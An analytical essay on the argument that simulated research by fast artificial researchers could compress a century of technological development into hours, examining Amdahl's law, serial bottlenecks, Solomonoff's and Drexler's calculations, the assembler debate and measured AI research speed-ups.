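# Simulating research: could computers compress a century of technological development into hours?

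## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Simulated research takes place entirely inside computers. Artificial researchers (software) do the mental work of scientists and engineers, and computed results replace experiments. Since the 1980s, a number of writers have argued that such research could compress a century of technological development into a very short time. In the strongest version of the argument, a century of development would take hours, and the only remaining limit would be what someone thinks to ask for.

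K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, published an early calculation of this kind in 1986. Recent claims are mostly milder. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, considered what would follow if AI made it possible to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", referring mainly to research on AI itself. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological development in less than a decade. A century of development in an hour would be nearly 90,000 times faster than a century in a decade, so evidence for the milder claim may provide very little support for the stronger one.

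### The premises in order

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Research consists of thinking and testing.
2. Thinking can run at electronic speed, because software can do it.
3. Computers can calculate the results of tests, so nobody has to wait for an experiment.
4. People or machines can build the designs that come out.
5. Therefore only the choice of goals limits progress.

The conclusion follows only if "can" means that software and computers leave no slow step anywhere between a question and a working device. It doesn't follow from the weaker claim that software can do some thinking and computers can calculate the results of some tests. Engineers have relied on both for decades without compressing a century of technological development into hours.

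In pure mathematics the strong reading comes close to being true. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers a world in which machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. In mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, DeBardeleben notes, the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive checks all fit inside a computer. One of his examples is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Its log lists 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that older reporting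 is patchy, and that the burst of records coincides with AI-assisted search but doesn't prove that AI caused it. Still, the example gives some idea of how a field can develop when researchers can test their ideas entirely on a computer.

Most technology depends on physical measurements, and as DeBardeleben puts it, "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." A simulation of a new alloy relies on parameters and approximations that somebody checked against real alloys, and there are no grounds for trusting its results beyond the range of those checks.

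The premise about building is easy to overlook because it concerns what happens after the research is finished. Construction and manufacturing time doesn't count if "development" means drawings and verified plans, but it does if the word means aircraft that fly and medicines that patients take. Compressing a century of development into hours is far more plausible in the first sense, and writers do not always make clear which sense they mean.

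### Three things that "simulating research" can mean

The phrase covers three activities, and each supports a different premise.

An engineer who computes the flow of air over a wing is simulating the object of study. This supports the premise that computers can calculate the results of tests. But a human still decides which wing to try and what the result means, and the simulation doesn't speed up that thinking.

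Simulating the researcher supports the premise that thinking can run at electronic speed, and it doesn't require simulating the object of study. For example, Google's Co-Scientist, which DeBardeleben describes, generates biomedical hypotheses and ranks them through debate between software agents. Human experts then choose which proposals to test in wet laboratories, where experiments run only as fast as the biology allows.

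Research also includes the organisation that connects researchers with one another and with their tests, through the division of labour, reviewing, approvals and the passing on of results. Simulating this organisation supports the premise that research consists only of thinking and testing. In human science that premise is false by a wide margin, because much of the time is spent on neither. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected figures on these delays. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review in each round. If a reviewer read a million times faster, peer review would still take almost 17 weeks. To remove that delay, software would have to take over the whole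 process, including the queue.

Sakana AI's AI Scientist combines the three. It takes an idea through code and experiments to a draft paper and a simulated review. All of this can be done on a computer because its subject is machine learning, where the thing being studied is itself software.

None of this supports the premise about building. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. Agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Faster agents would produce more candidates without making more room in the schedule.

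### The speed factor

The speed factor is the number of times faster than a human a system does the same work. A century, counting leap years, has 36,525 days, or 876,600 hours. Compressing a century of work into one hour requires a speed factor of about 877,000. Compressing it into a day requires 36,525, into a year 100, and into a decade 10. Altman's decade in a year corresponds to a factor of 10, and his decade in a month to a factor of 120.

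At a speedup of 877,000, an artificial researcher does about ten days of human work in one second of machine time, but it loses some of that advantage whenever it has to wait for something. A simulation that takes eight hours on a supercomputer would be equivalent to an 800-year wait for the researcher, and would take eight times the one hour allowed for the entire century of development. If only the thinking is sped up, every remaining wait becomes longer relative to it, including waits for other computations.

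MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the scale by imagining the years since 1925 replayed at ten times the speed. The discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would then be about 200 days apart. If a century were compressed into a day, they would be less than two hours apart. But developing the bomb required building whole industrial plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone could not have built them in that time.

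Making researchers faster is also different from adding more of them. One researcher who runs a thousand times faster can follow a single train of thought for the equivalent of a thousand years in one calendar year. A thousand researchers at ordinary speed work the same number of hours, but they can match the fast researcher only if the work divides into independent pieces.

### Amdahl's law and serial time

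Engineers met this problem in computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the view that big gains in computing could come only from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in real programs went on data housekeeping, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, with each step having to wait for the one before. He thought designers might halve the share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even then, housekeeping alone would limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential speed, however many processors it had.

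His paper contains no equations. The rule that now carries his name, in its usual form, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by work that can go faster, s is the factor by which that work speeds up, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. If the original job lasts one unit of time, the part that doesn't speed up still takes 1 − p and the rest takes p/s. S is the old total divided by the new one. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

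The work that AI does not speed up can keep the overall gain low. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that if AI did 40 per cent of the work in science 90 times faster, science as a whole would go only about 65 per cent faster.

A century of progress in one line of medicine might need five clinical trials of three years each, with the design of each trial depending on the result of the previous one. The trials occupy 15 of the hundred years, so 1 − p is 0.15 and p is 0.85. If everything else goes ten times faster, the century takes 23.5 years. If everything else goes a hundred times faster, it takes just under 16 years, which achieves nearly all of the possible gain. At a speed factor of 877,000, the other 85 years shrink to 51 minutes and the century takes 15 years and 51 minutes, a speed-up of 6.7.

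Those 15 years are serial time, meaning time taken by steps that must follow one another, which extra workers or machines cannot shorten. Only the longest chain of dependent steps counts, so the durations of trials that run side by side are not added together. If all five trials could start on the same day, they would take three years and the ceiling would rise to 33.

To fit a century of development into a day, the unaccelerated serial time, U, must be less than 24 hours, because the accelerated work also takes some time. If U is 12 hours, the accelerated work has to fit into the other 12, which doubles the necessary speed factor to about 73,000. If U is 24 hours or more, no speed factor is enough.

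| A century compressed into | Speed factor if everything speeds up | Unaccelerated serial time must stay below | As a share of the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| a decade | 10 | 10 years | 10% |
| a year | 100 | 1 year | 1% |
| a day | 36,525 | 24 hours | 0.0027% |
| an hour | 876,600 | 60 minutes | 0.00011% |

Compressing a century into a day leaves an average of about 2.4 seconds of waiting for each day of the original calendar. A single overnight cell culture would take up much of that day. Compressing a century into a decade leaves ten years for trials and construction, so the two claims need separate assessment.

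Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same rule to a single project, using months instead of shares. Total time is compressible time divided by the acceleration factor, plus non-compressible time. Their hypothetical project takes 36 months, with 24 of mental work and 12 of laboratory work, and 3 of the laboratory months are biological waiting that cannot be shortened. If AI makes the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work doesn't change, the project takes 12.2 months. If automation also makes the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months. Biological waiting then rises from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent, and even infinite speed elsewhere would raise the overall speedup only from 10 times to 12 times. The example deliberately excludes replacing biological experiments with computation, which is how a defender of the argument would want to eliminate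 the three months of waiting. It therefore describes a case where the premise about computed tests fails.

Computation also involves steps that must run one after another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on the limits of parallel computing in machine learning, includes physical systems among its examples of inherently serial problems, in which later steps depend on earlier ones no matter how many processors are used. Moving a test into a computer may therefore shorten the wait enormously without eliminating it.

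### Two ways around the ceiling

Amdahl's law is arithmetic and nobody disputes it. The dispute is over whether p stays put, and whether the job stays the same.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged the assumption that the job stays the same size. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical programs, with serial shares between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, on a machine with 1,024 processors. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported 1,016 to 1,021. Their speed-ups were higher because they let the problem grow with the machine, as users with more computing power normally do. The parallel part grew and the serial part did not, so the serial share shrank. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which could take on more routine problems in the same time even where they cannot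 finish a given problem sooner.

Research can get around this delay by advancing in other fields, but that changes what the century contains. The five trials still take 15 years, though artificial researchers could meanwhile make many advances in fields that need no trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on something close to this when they argue that a century's worth of progress could arrive in a decade even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics. Whether that counts depends on whether "a century of development" means the particular advances the next hundred years would have brought or an equal amount of progress of any kind.

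The other way around the limit is to raise p. Amdahl granted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and that it is hard to foresee how they will overcome the next. Abundant thinking could help by reducing the number of experiments needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that when experiments are the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to choosing and designing the most useful ones. A better-designed programme might need two trials in sequence instead of five. Economists call the degree to which one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution, and the results of their bottleneck models depend largely on its value. But two trials would still take six years, which is far too long to fit a century of development into a day. Substitution would have to be nearly complete to help the strongest version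 of the argument.

### The four assumptions

The argument therefore rests on four assumptions that evidence can support or weaken. First, artificial researchers must do useful work at very high speed, at least 36,525 times human speed to fit a century into a day. Second, simulation must be accurate enough to replace experiments and fast enough not to cause long delays of its own. Third, only a few physical steps can be unavoidable, and the longest chain of them must fit within the time allowed in the table. Fourth, research must not run into steep diminishing returns, where each further advance takes more effort than the last. This could happen even if every test were instant. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade, ten times the usual pace, would require total research effort to rise 600-fold or more over that decade.

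## Early versions of the argument and their critics

The four assumptions came from several writers. Between 1964 and 1978, Stanisław Lem, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each worked out part of the case for artificial researchers, but none of them calculated how much technological development would fit into a given time. Ray Solomonoff attempted that calculation in 1985 by imagining many more researchers, and Drexler attempted it in 1986 by imagining much faster ones.

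### The forerunners

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem argued that science had been growing exponentially and would eventually run out of people to do it. He proposed growing information automatically, roughly as evolution had produced working organisms without a designer. An artificial process would generate theories and keep the ones that fitted the world, without a scientist's involvement. Lem described the principle but was far from having a design for such a machine.

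The British mathematician I. J. Good added feedback to the argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this passage in an essay for NASA's *Vision-21* symposium proceedings (1993). In the passage, Good gives no pace for the explosion and doesn't account for the time needed to build each machine before it can design the next.

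In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec, then at Stanford, compared the computing power of human vision with that of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time. He estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to the image, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought electronics could close a gap of that size in ten years. He also thought more computing power would speed up AI research, because researchers could compare competing methods by running them instead of searching for methods efficient enough for weak machines.

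Moravec wrote that once machines could think as well as people, they could work as programmers and engineers and improve their own software and hardware. He also described a surgical procedure that would replace a brain, a small clump of neurons at a time, with a computer simulation. The patient could then turn up a control labelled "speed" and think a thousand times faster. At that rate, a century of thought would take a little over five weeks. Moravec considered this a minor benefit compared with being able to copy and edit a mind, and he didn't use it to calculate the speed of research. His ten-year forecast for human-level machines was much too early.

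### Solomonoff's equation

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wrote an equation for the kind of feedback that Good had described. He considered a community of human and artificial computer scientists whose work makes computers cheaper. As computers get cheaper, the same money buys more artificial computer scientists, who make computers cheaper still.

Let c be the size of the community, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start. R is annual spending on artificial scientists, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

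dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. The second means that the rate of improvement in computing is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Computing costs were halving about every four years with the human community alone, so Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Combining the equations gives

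dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R, which exponential growth would never do. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R = 1, about 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Even spending a hundred times as much shortens the wait by a factor of less than five.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he considered equivalent to the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of halving would cut the price to about 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year then gives an R of 0.1, so the equation starts in 2025 and diverges in about 2036. The date also depends on having the software by then. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck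 was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take from 1 to 50 years.

He didn't believe in the infinity, noting that when one appears in science, it usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within the 11 years. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, lasers and digital computers, and he suggested that a scientific community a hundred times larger might introduce as much in a single year.

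With R = 0.1, the equation concentrates progress just before the divergence. The community takes a little over five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, and it passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the divergence. The first century's worth of research, meaning a hundred years of work by the original community, takes all but the last 16 hours of the 11 years, and every later century's worth is done in those 16 hours.

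The equation produces centuries of research in hours only because it has no term for the time it takes to build anything. By the start of the last 16 hours, the cost of computing has halved 25 times and is halving again every six hours or so. Solomonoff himself observed that past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. To keep up, engineers would have to design, build and start up the equivalent of a new chip industry within hours. If the equation included any fixed delay between a design and a working factory, growth could still be very fast, but c would not become infinite at a finite date.

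The equation also assumes that a community a hundred times larger makes progress a hundred times faster. In an afterword, Solomonoff suggested that this was too cautious. Human scientists communicate mostly through speech, while the parts of a large machine would have rapid access to one another in full detail, so a machine n times larger should be much more than n times as productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, estimate that a tenfold faster pace would require a 600-fold increase in research effort.

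### Drexler's millionfold machine

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in exact positions. Its fifth chapter, on thinking machines, contains the calculation behind the claim that computers could compress a century of technological development into hours.

Drexler began by comparing the speeds of brains and electronics. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches were already some hundred million times faster. He reasoned that an electronic device organised like a brain should think about a million times faster than a brain. Assemblers could also make the device very small, which would shorten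 the signal paths and make it more than ten million times faster, but Drexler expected heat to become a problem and used a factor of a million in his example.

A machine that thought a million times faster than a brain and used the same energy for each step would give off a million times as much heat. A brain runs on roughly 15 watts, so the machine would need 15 megawatts. Drexler imagined it as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. About three tonnes of water would flow through it each minute and leave close to boiling.

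A machine that thinks a million times faster than a human engineer would do a calendar year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Because the engineer works only about eight hours a day and the machine never stops, it would finish an engineer's year of design work every ten seconds. In an hour it would do 360 years of such work, or in Drexler's words "the work of centuries".

The comparison of signal speeds shows that nothing about electronics prevents a brain-like device from running a million times faster than a brain. It doesn't show that anyone can build such a device or knows how to organise it, and machines that work in a completely different way needn't be faster by the same factor.

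Drexler knew that experiments would slow his machine down, but he gave two reasons why the delay would be shorter than readers might expect. First, designers would need fewer experiments. Engineers test ordinary materials a lot because they are unpredictable. For example, nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since that depends on tiny cracks left by its processing. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less. Second, assemblers would speed up the remaining experiments by building microscopic apparatus in minutes and running a million experiments at once.

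Both reasons depend on assemblers. Without them, the machine has to wait for ordinary materials and ordinary laboratories. Even with them, "minutes" is a long delay for a machine that can do six engineer-years of work in one minute. Sixty one-minute experiments that each depended on the one before would use up the whole hour, however many others ran in parallel.

### One engineer's centuries

The 360 years are those of a single engineer, whereas a century of development is the work of millions of people investigating different things at the same time.

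UNESCO counts about 9 million researchers worldwide. If that number stayed constant, a century of world research would take 900 million researcher-years. One of Drexler's machines does 360 researcher-years in an hour, so finishing in an hour would take 2.5 million machines. At 15 megawatts each, they would need 37.5 terawatts. World electricity generation averages roughly 3.5 terawatts, less than a tenth of that.

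| A century of world research completed in | Machines | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| an hour | 2.5 million | 37.5 terawatts |
| a day | 104,000 | 1.6 terawatts |
| a year | 285 | 4.3 gigawatts |
| a decade | 29 | 0.4 gigawatts |

The total energy is the same in every row: 37.5 terawatt-hours, or about 11 hours of world electricity generation. That is only 42 kilowatt-hours per researcher-year. The one-hour version is so demanding because all the energy must be delivered within that hour. Over a year, a few large power stations could supply it.

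These figures cover only thinking and leave out the electricity for simulations, which could be much larger. They depend on a century of research dividing neatly among the machines and on Drexler's assumption that the machines match the brain's energy efficiency. They don't describe the speeds or costs of actual AI systems.

Drexler did consider groups of machines. He cited John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who pointed out that if engineers could put one artificial mind in a metal skull, they could put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. On the same assumptions about working hours, those minds would do a century of world research in about three years, which is about 25,000 times slower than doing it in an hour.

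### Design-ahead and the two-week revolution

Drexler also proposed a way to compress development without fast thinking machines, called design-ahead. Engineers use known science to design devices in detail before anyone has the tools to build them. They could spend years designing and simulating molecular machines on ordinary computers, so that the designs would be ready when the first assembler worked.

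Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist, took this idea further in B. C. Crandall's collection *Nanotechnology* (1996). In his "two-week revolution" scenario, engineers have already simulated a large stock of designs and start building them as soon as they have a working assembler, so the change reaches the rest of the world almost at once.

Design-ahead compresses only the arrival of new technology, because the research has already been done by then. Suppose that engineers spend twenty years preparing designs and then build them all in two weeks. People outside the project would see twenty years of progress in two weeks, about 500 times the usual pace, although the designers worked at normal speed. Shortening the design stage as well would require artificial researchers. But design-ahead does show that long delays need not add up, because designers can keep working while they wait for a tool.

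The method requires people to know a good deal about future technology. Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition, includes a foreword by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. Minsky thought it virtually impossible to predict the details of technology more than about half a century ahead. He argued that anyone who could foresee technology that clearly could probably achieve the same things much sooner. His own forecast was relatively mild: once people could build things atom by atom, fifty years might bring more change than had occurred since near-medieval times. That corresponds to a speed factor of around ten.

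### The chemists' objections

In the summer of 1990, the American magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a debate on assemblers. Simson Garfinkel argued against them in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, and Drexler replied. Garfinkel, a science journalist with a degree in chemistry, had shown Drexler's work to chemists and physicists. He reported that many of them laughed and others refused to comment.

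Critics mainly complained that Drexler treated atoms as if they were wooden balls and sticks. Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they wouldn't behave like rigid gears. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but might not have enough energy to let go of it. Proteins move groups of atoms around, but each protein usually handles only one or two kinds. The arm also couldn't be guided by sight, because visible light has a wavelength fifty to a hundred times the size of a molecule.

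Drexler answered that an assembler wouldn't need to see or to grab loose atoms. Its arm would pick up specialised tools with standard handles, each already carrying a reactive molecule, from something like a conveyor belt, much as an industrial robot does. Enzyme-like machinery would load the tools with molecules from the surrounding solution. He agreed that vibration was a crucial problem at this scale, but said he had analysed it quantitatively.

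Garfinkel and Drexler disagreed about a ring of four atoms in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer. Such rings force carbon bonds to an angle of about 90 degrees instead of the usual 109.5, and Garfinkel took the reported behaviour of a similar molecule as evidence that the rings would start to disintegrate at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that the molecules don't fall apart at that temperature but react with each other when they meet, and that the computer's structure would prevent them from meeting. He said that Rick Danheiser, an MIT chemist whom Garfinkel had quoted against him, agreed on this point.

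Drexler seems to have had the better of that exchange. But Garfinkel also argued more generally that nobody can be certain a proposed molecule is stable without making it. This matters a great deal for design-ahead, because a design for a machine with a million atoms relies on a huge number of such judgements, and if a few are wrong, the engineers will find out only when they try to build it.

Drexler defended his work by arguing that engineers can allow for what they don't know by avoiding areas where the science is uncertain and choosing designs that would work across the whole range of uncertainty. He compared it to the work of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. They were right, but people landed there three decades later, using different designs and after an immense programme of testing.

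He also conceded that no one was likely to build the devices he had described, because engineers would have better designs by the time the tools existed. Garfinkel wanted him to attach that statement to every structure he published. The concession is reasonable for a feasibility study, which only has to show that some device of a certain kind could work, but Kaehler's scenario needs many finished designs that work when somebody builds them.

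Neither man discussed how fast research could go, but their debate matters to the argument about speed because Drexler relied on assemblers both to reduce the need for experiments and to build what his thinking machines designed.

### What became of assemblers

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since the book appeared. In the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler wrote that he had dropped the idea of tiny machines that copy themselves because further study showed it to be needlessly complex and inefficient. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he replaced them with desktop-sized factories. Meanwhile, by his account, "nanotechnology" had become a popular label for research on small particles, thin coatings and transistors, and the leaders of that research wanted nothing to do with stories about self-replicating robots. He blamed this for making molecular manufacturing taboo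 in the United States for a decade.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was the most prominent opponent. His objections resembled Garfinkel's, including the problem of atoms that stick to the arm. He and Drexler published an exchange of letters in 2003. Drexler thought Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press, but Drexler was a party to the dispute.

A committee of the US National Research Council examined the technical case in 2006, including error rates, speed of operation and energy efficiency. It concluded that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models. The report didn't dismiss Drexler's ideas as impossible, and he welcomed it as an informed judgement after twenty years of confusion. But it counts against design-ahead, because the committee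 wouldn't rely on the calculations without experiments, even though computing power had, by Drexler's own figure, grown 10,000-fold since 1986.

Other forms of molecular engineering did make progress. By 2006 researchers could design a structure of a million atoms out of DNA and make it in one working day, and they could design a new protein in weeks. Drexler proposed combining these techniques as a route to his factories.

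Even the factories he hoped for would be too slow for the strongest version of the argument. He estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products "in hours or less". If one factory could copy itself in an hour, and each copy did the same, going from one factory to a billion would take 30 hours. That would transform the world economy, but it would still take more than a day.

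AI systems also began doing some research before assemblers existed, the reverse of the order Drexler expected. He thought assemblers would build the fastest thinking machines, which could then use assemblers for their experiments. Today's AI systems run on chips from conventional factories and depend on conventional laboratories for physical tests.

### Vinge and Hanson

Vinge's 1993 essay is best known for predicting a technological "singularity", a point beyond which people can no longer foresee events because something more intelligent than they are is driving those events. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up because machines would simulate faster than people can. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because natural selection has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can imagine the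 results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

The comparison leaves out accuracy. Natural selection is slow, but it acts on organisms in their actual environment, so it doesn't rely on predictions about physics. People and computers make predictions that can be wrong, which is why engineers still build prototypes.

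Vinge was sceptical about speed for another reason. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human one but runs faster, and he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. A thousand years of a dog's life might not add up to a single human insight. If some discoveries need a better mind and not just more time, running artificial researchers faster doesn't guarantee a century of progress.

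He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware might stop improving because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would then have very powerful computers but no runaway progress. Solomonoff's equation rules this out because it assumes that every addition to the research community speeds up improvement by the same amount.

In *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea of a sudden acceleration by asking what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Such growth requires very high returns on even the least attractive projects that investors still fund, so the technology would have to improve nearly every kind of capital, not just make a few excellent investments even better. This is an economic version of the bottleneck problem, with power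 stations, roads and training among the slow steps. Hanson didn't rule out such a technology. A working assembler together with good artificial engineers might qualify, though artificial engineers probably wouldn't be enough without the assembler.

### Where imagination comes in

The claim that imagination would be the only remaining limit is reconstructed from these ideas, not quoted from any of the works above. These writers mostly had other limits in mind. Drexler expected technology to advance rapidly until it reached the limits set by natural law, and then to level off. Solomonoff worried about whether people could understand and make good use of so many inventions at once. He hoped intelligent machines would explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

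Of the early versions, Drexler's is closest to the later claim. He imagined a world in which automated engineers design devices near the limits of what is possible and assemblers make whatever they are told to, so people contribute only the request. But he assumed a general-purpose manufacturing machine, which simulation alone would not supply.

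## How fast and how well artificial researchers work

Solomonoff and Drexler had to imagine their artificial researchers. Companies and universities now run software that reads papers, analyses data and writes up results, so people can time the work and ask experts to check it. These systems are fast, though far slower than Drexler's millionfold machine, and much of their speed comes from running many copies of the same model at once.

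### One fast mind or many copies

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. It uses "depth" to mean faster sequential computation, which speeds up a single mind, and "breadth" to mean more parallel computation, which lets many copies run at the same time.

Adding more artificial researchers is easier than making each one think faster. Anyone who has a program can copy it with its memory, so the copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a human specialist takes years to train. Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, on present trends, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would make it about a million times cheaper after ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse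 estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Both figures mainly measure how much thinking people can afford, and are little help in predicting how soon a single train of thought can finish.

Suppose a research programme contains W years of work for one person, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes C years. With n copies running at s times human speed, the time T can't be less than either of these amounts:

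T ≥ W / (n × s)

T ≥ C / s

Adding copies lowers only the first limit. If the programme contains 1,000 years of work and its longest chain takes 10 years, a hundred copies working at human speed need at least 10 years, and so do a million. A hundred copies that each think a hundred times faster could finish in about five weeks.

Copies can shorten a chain of steps by working ahead. If a step has ten possible outcomes, ten copies can start on the next step at once, each assuming a different outcome. But the number of copies needed grows tenfold with every further step. Working six steps ahead takes about a million copies and makes the chain at most seven times shorter. It also requires somebody to list the possible outcomes in advance. In practice, copies also duplicate some of one another's work.

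### The 10,000-fold estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a superhuman AI running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. They explain the figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that such an AI would probably kill everyone.

Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. At a billion sequential operations a second, a machine could do the work of a million successive spikes each second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. The 1,000 counts only sequential steps, so hundreds of transistors could switch at each step.

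They consider a thousand operations generous for passing on a spike, but that figure doesn't include determining whether the neuron fires. They say there is no consensus on how many transistors it would take to simulate that step, though they would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand operations. They present the comparison as a lower bound on what is physically possible, not as a forecast of how anyone will build an AI.

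At 10,000 times human speed, a century of uninterrupted thought takes about 88 hours, and a century of one person's eight-hour days takes about 29. These figures cover only thinking. An experiment that lasts one day would take as long as 27 years of thought at that speed. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs would have to spend time on physical tests, but say this probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. The comparison of transistors with neurons doesn't support that second claim.

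Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calls it misleading to infer from a chip's clock speed that an AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than a person. Present language models write anything from a few dozen to a few hundred words a second, depending on the model and the chips. At 50 words a second, each word takes 20 milliseconds. In that time, a chip with a billion clock ticks a second goes through 20 million ticks, and a fast neuron can fire twice. The chip's electronics are as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but the model has to pass each word through many layers of calculation in sequence and move huge quantities of numbers in and out of memory.

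This means that nobody can get a 10,000-fold speed-up just by running today's models on today's chips. The estimate could still be right, because Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing what hardware could do, and somebody may find a way to organise it that wastes fewer ticks.

In the comments under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a reader raised the speed of light as a further constraint. It matters more at Drexler's factor of a million than at 10,000 times human speed. At 10,000 times, the hundredth of a second between two spikes shrinks to a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres, so the machine could still fill a large building. At a million times, light travels only three metres between spikes, so the machine would have to be about the size of a room.

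Genewein and colleagues' description of superintelligence requires much less speed. Their informal standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time, so it could still take a year on each such problem.

### What people have timed

A model that writes 50 words a second is 75 times faster than a person typing 40 words a minute, and 20 times faster than ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute. If writing speed were all that mattered, a factor of 75 would compress a century into 16 months. But writing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, because a model may write thousands of words of working to reach an answer that an expert sees immediately, so it makes more sense to time whole tasks.

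Hebenstreit and colleagues collected such timings for their review of biomedical research.

| Task | Who did the work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting tasks | people with AI help | 1.3 |
| Professional writing | people with AI help | 1.7 |
| Coding | people with AI help | 2.2 |
| Finding genes whose activity differs between samples | AI alone | 120–140 |
| Writing an encyclopaedia-style article on a scientific topic | AI alone | 75–300 |
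| A computational study, from literature search to results | AI alone | 150–300 |

Amdahl's law would predict the gap between the two halves of the table. A person working with an AI still has to read, decide and correct, and that part of the job doesn't get much faster.

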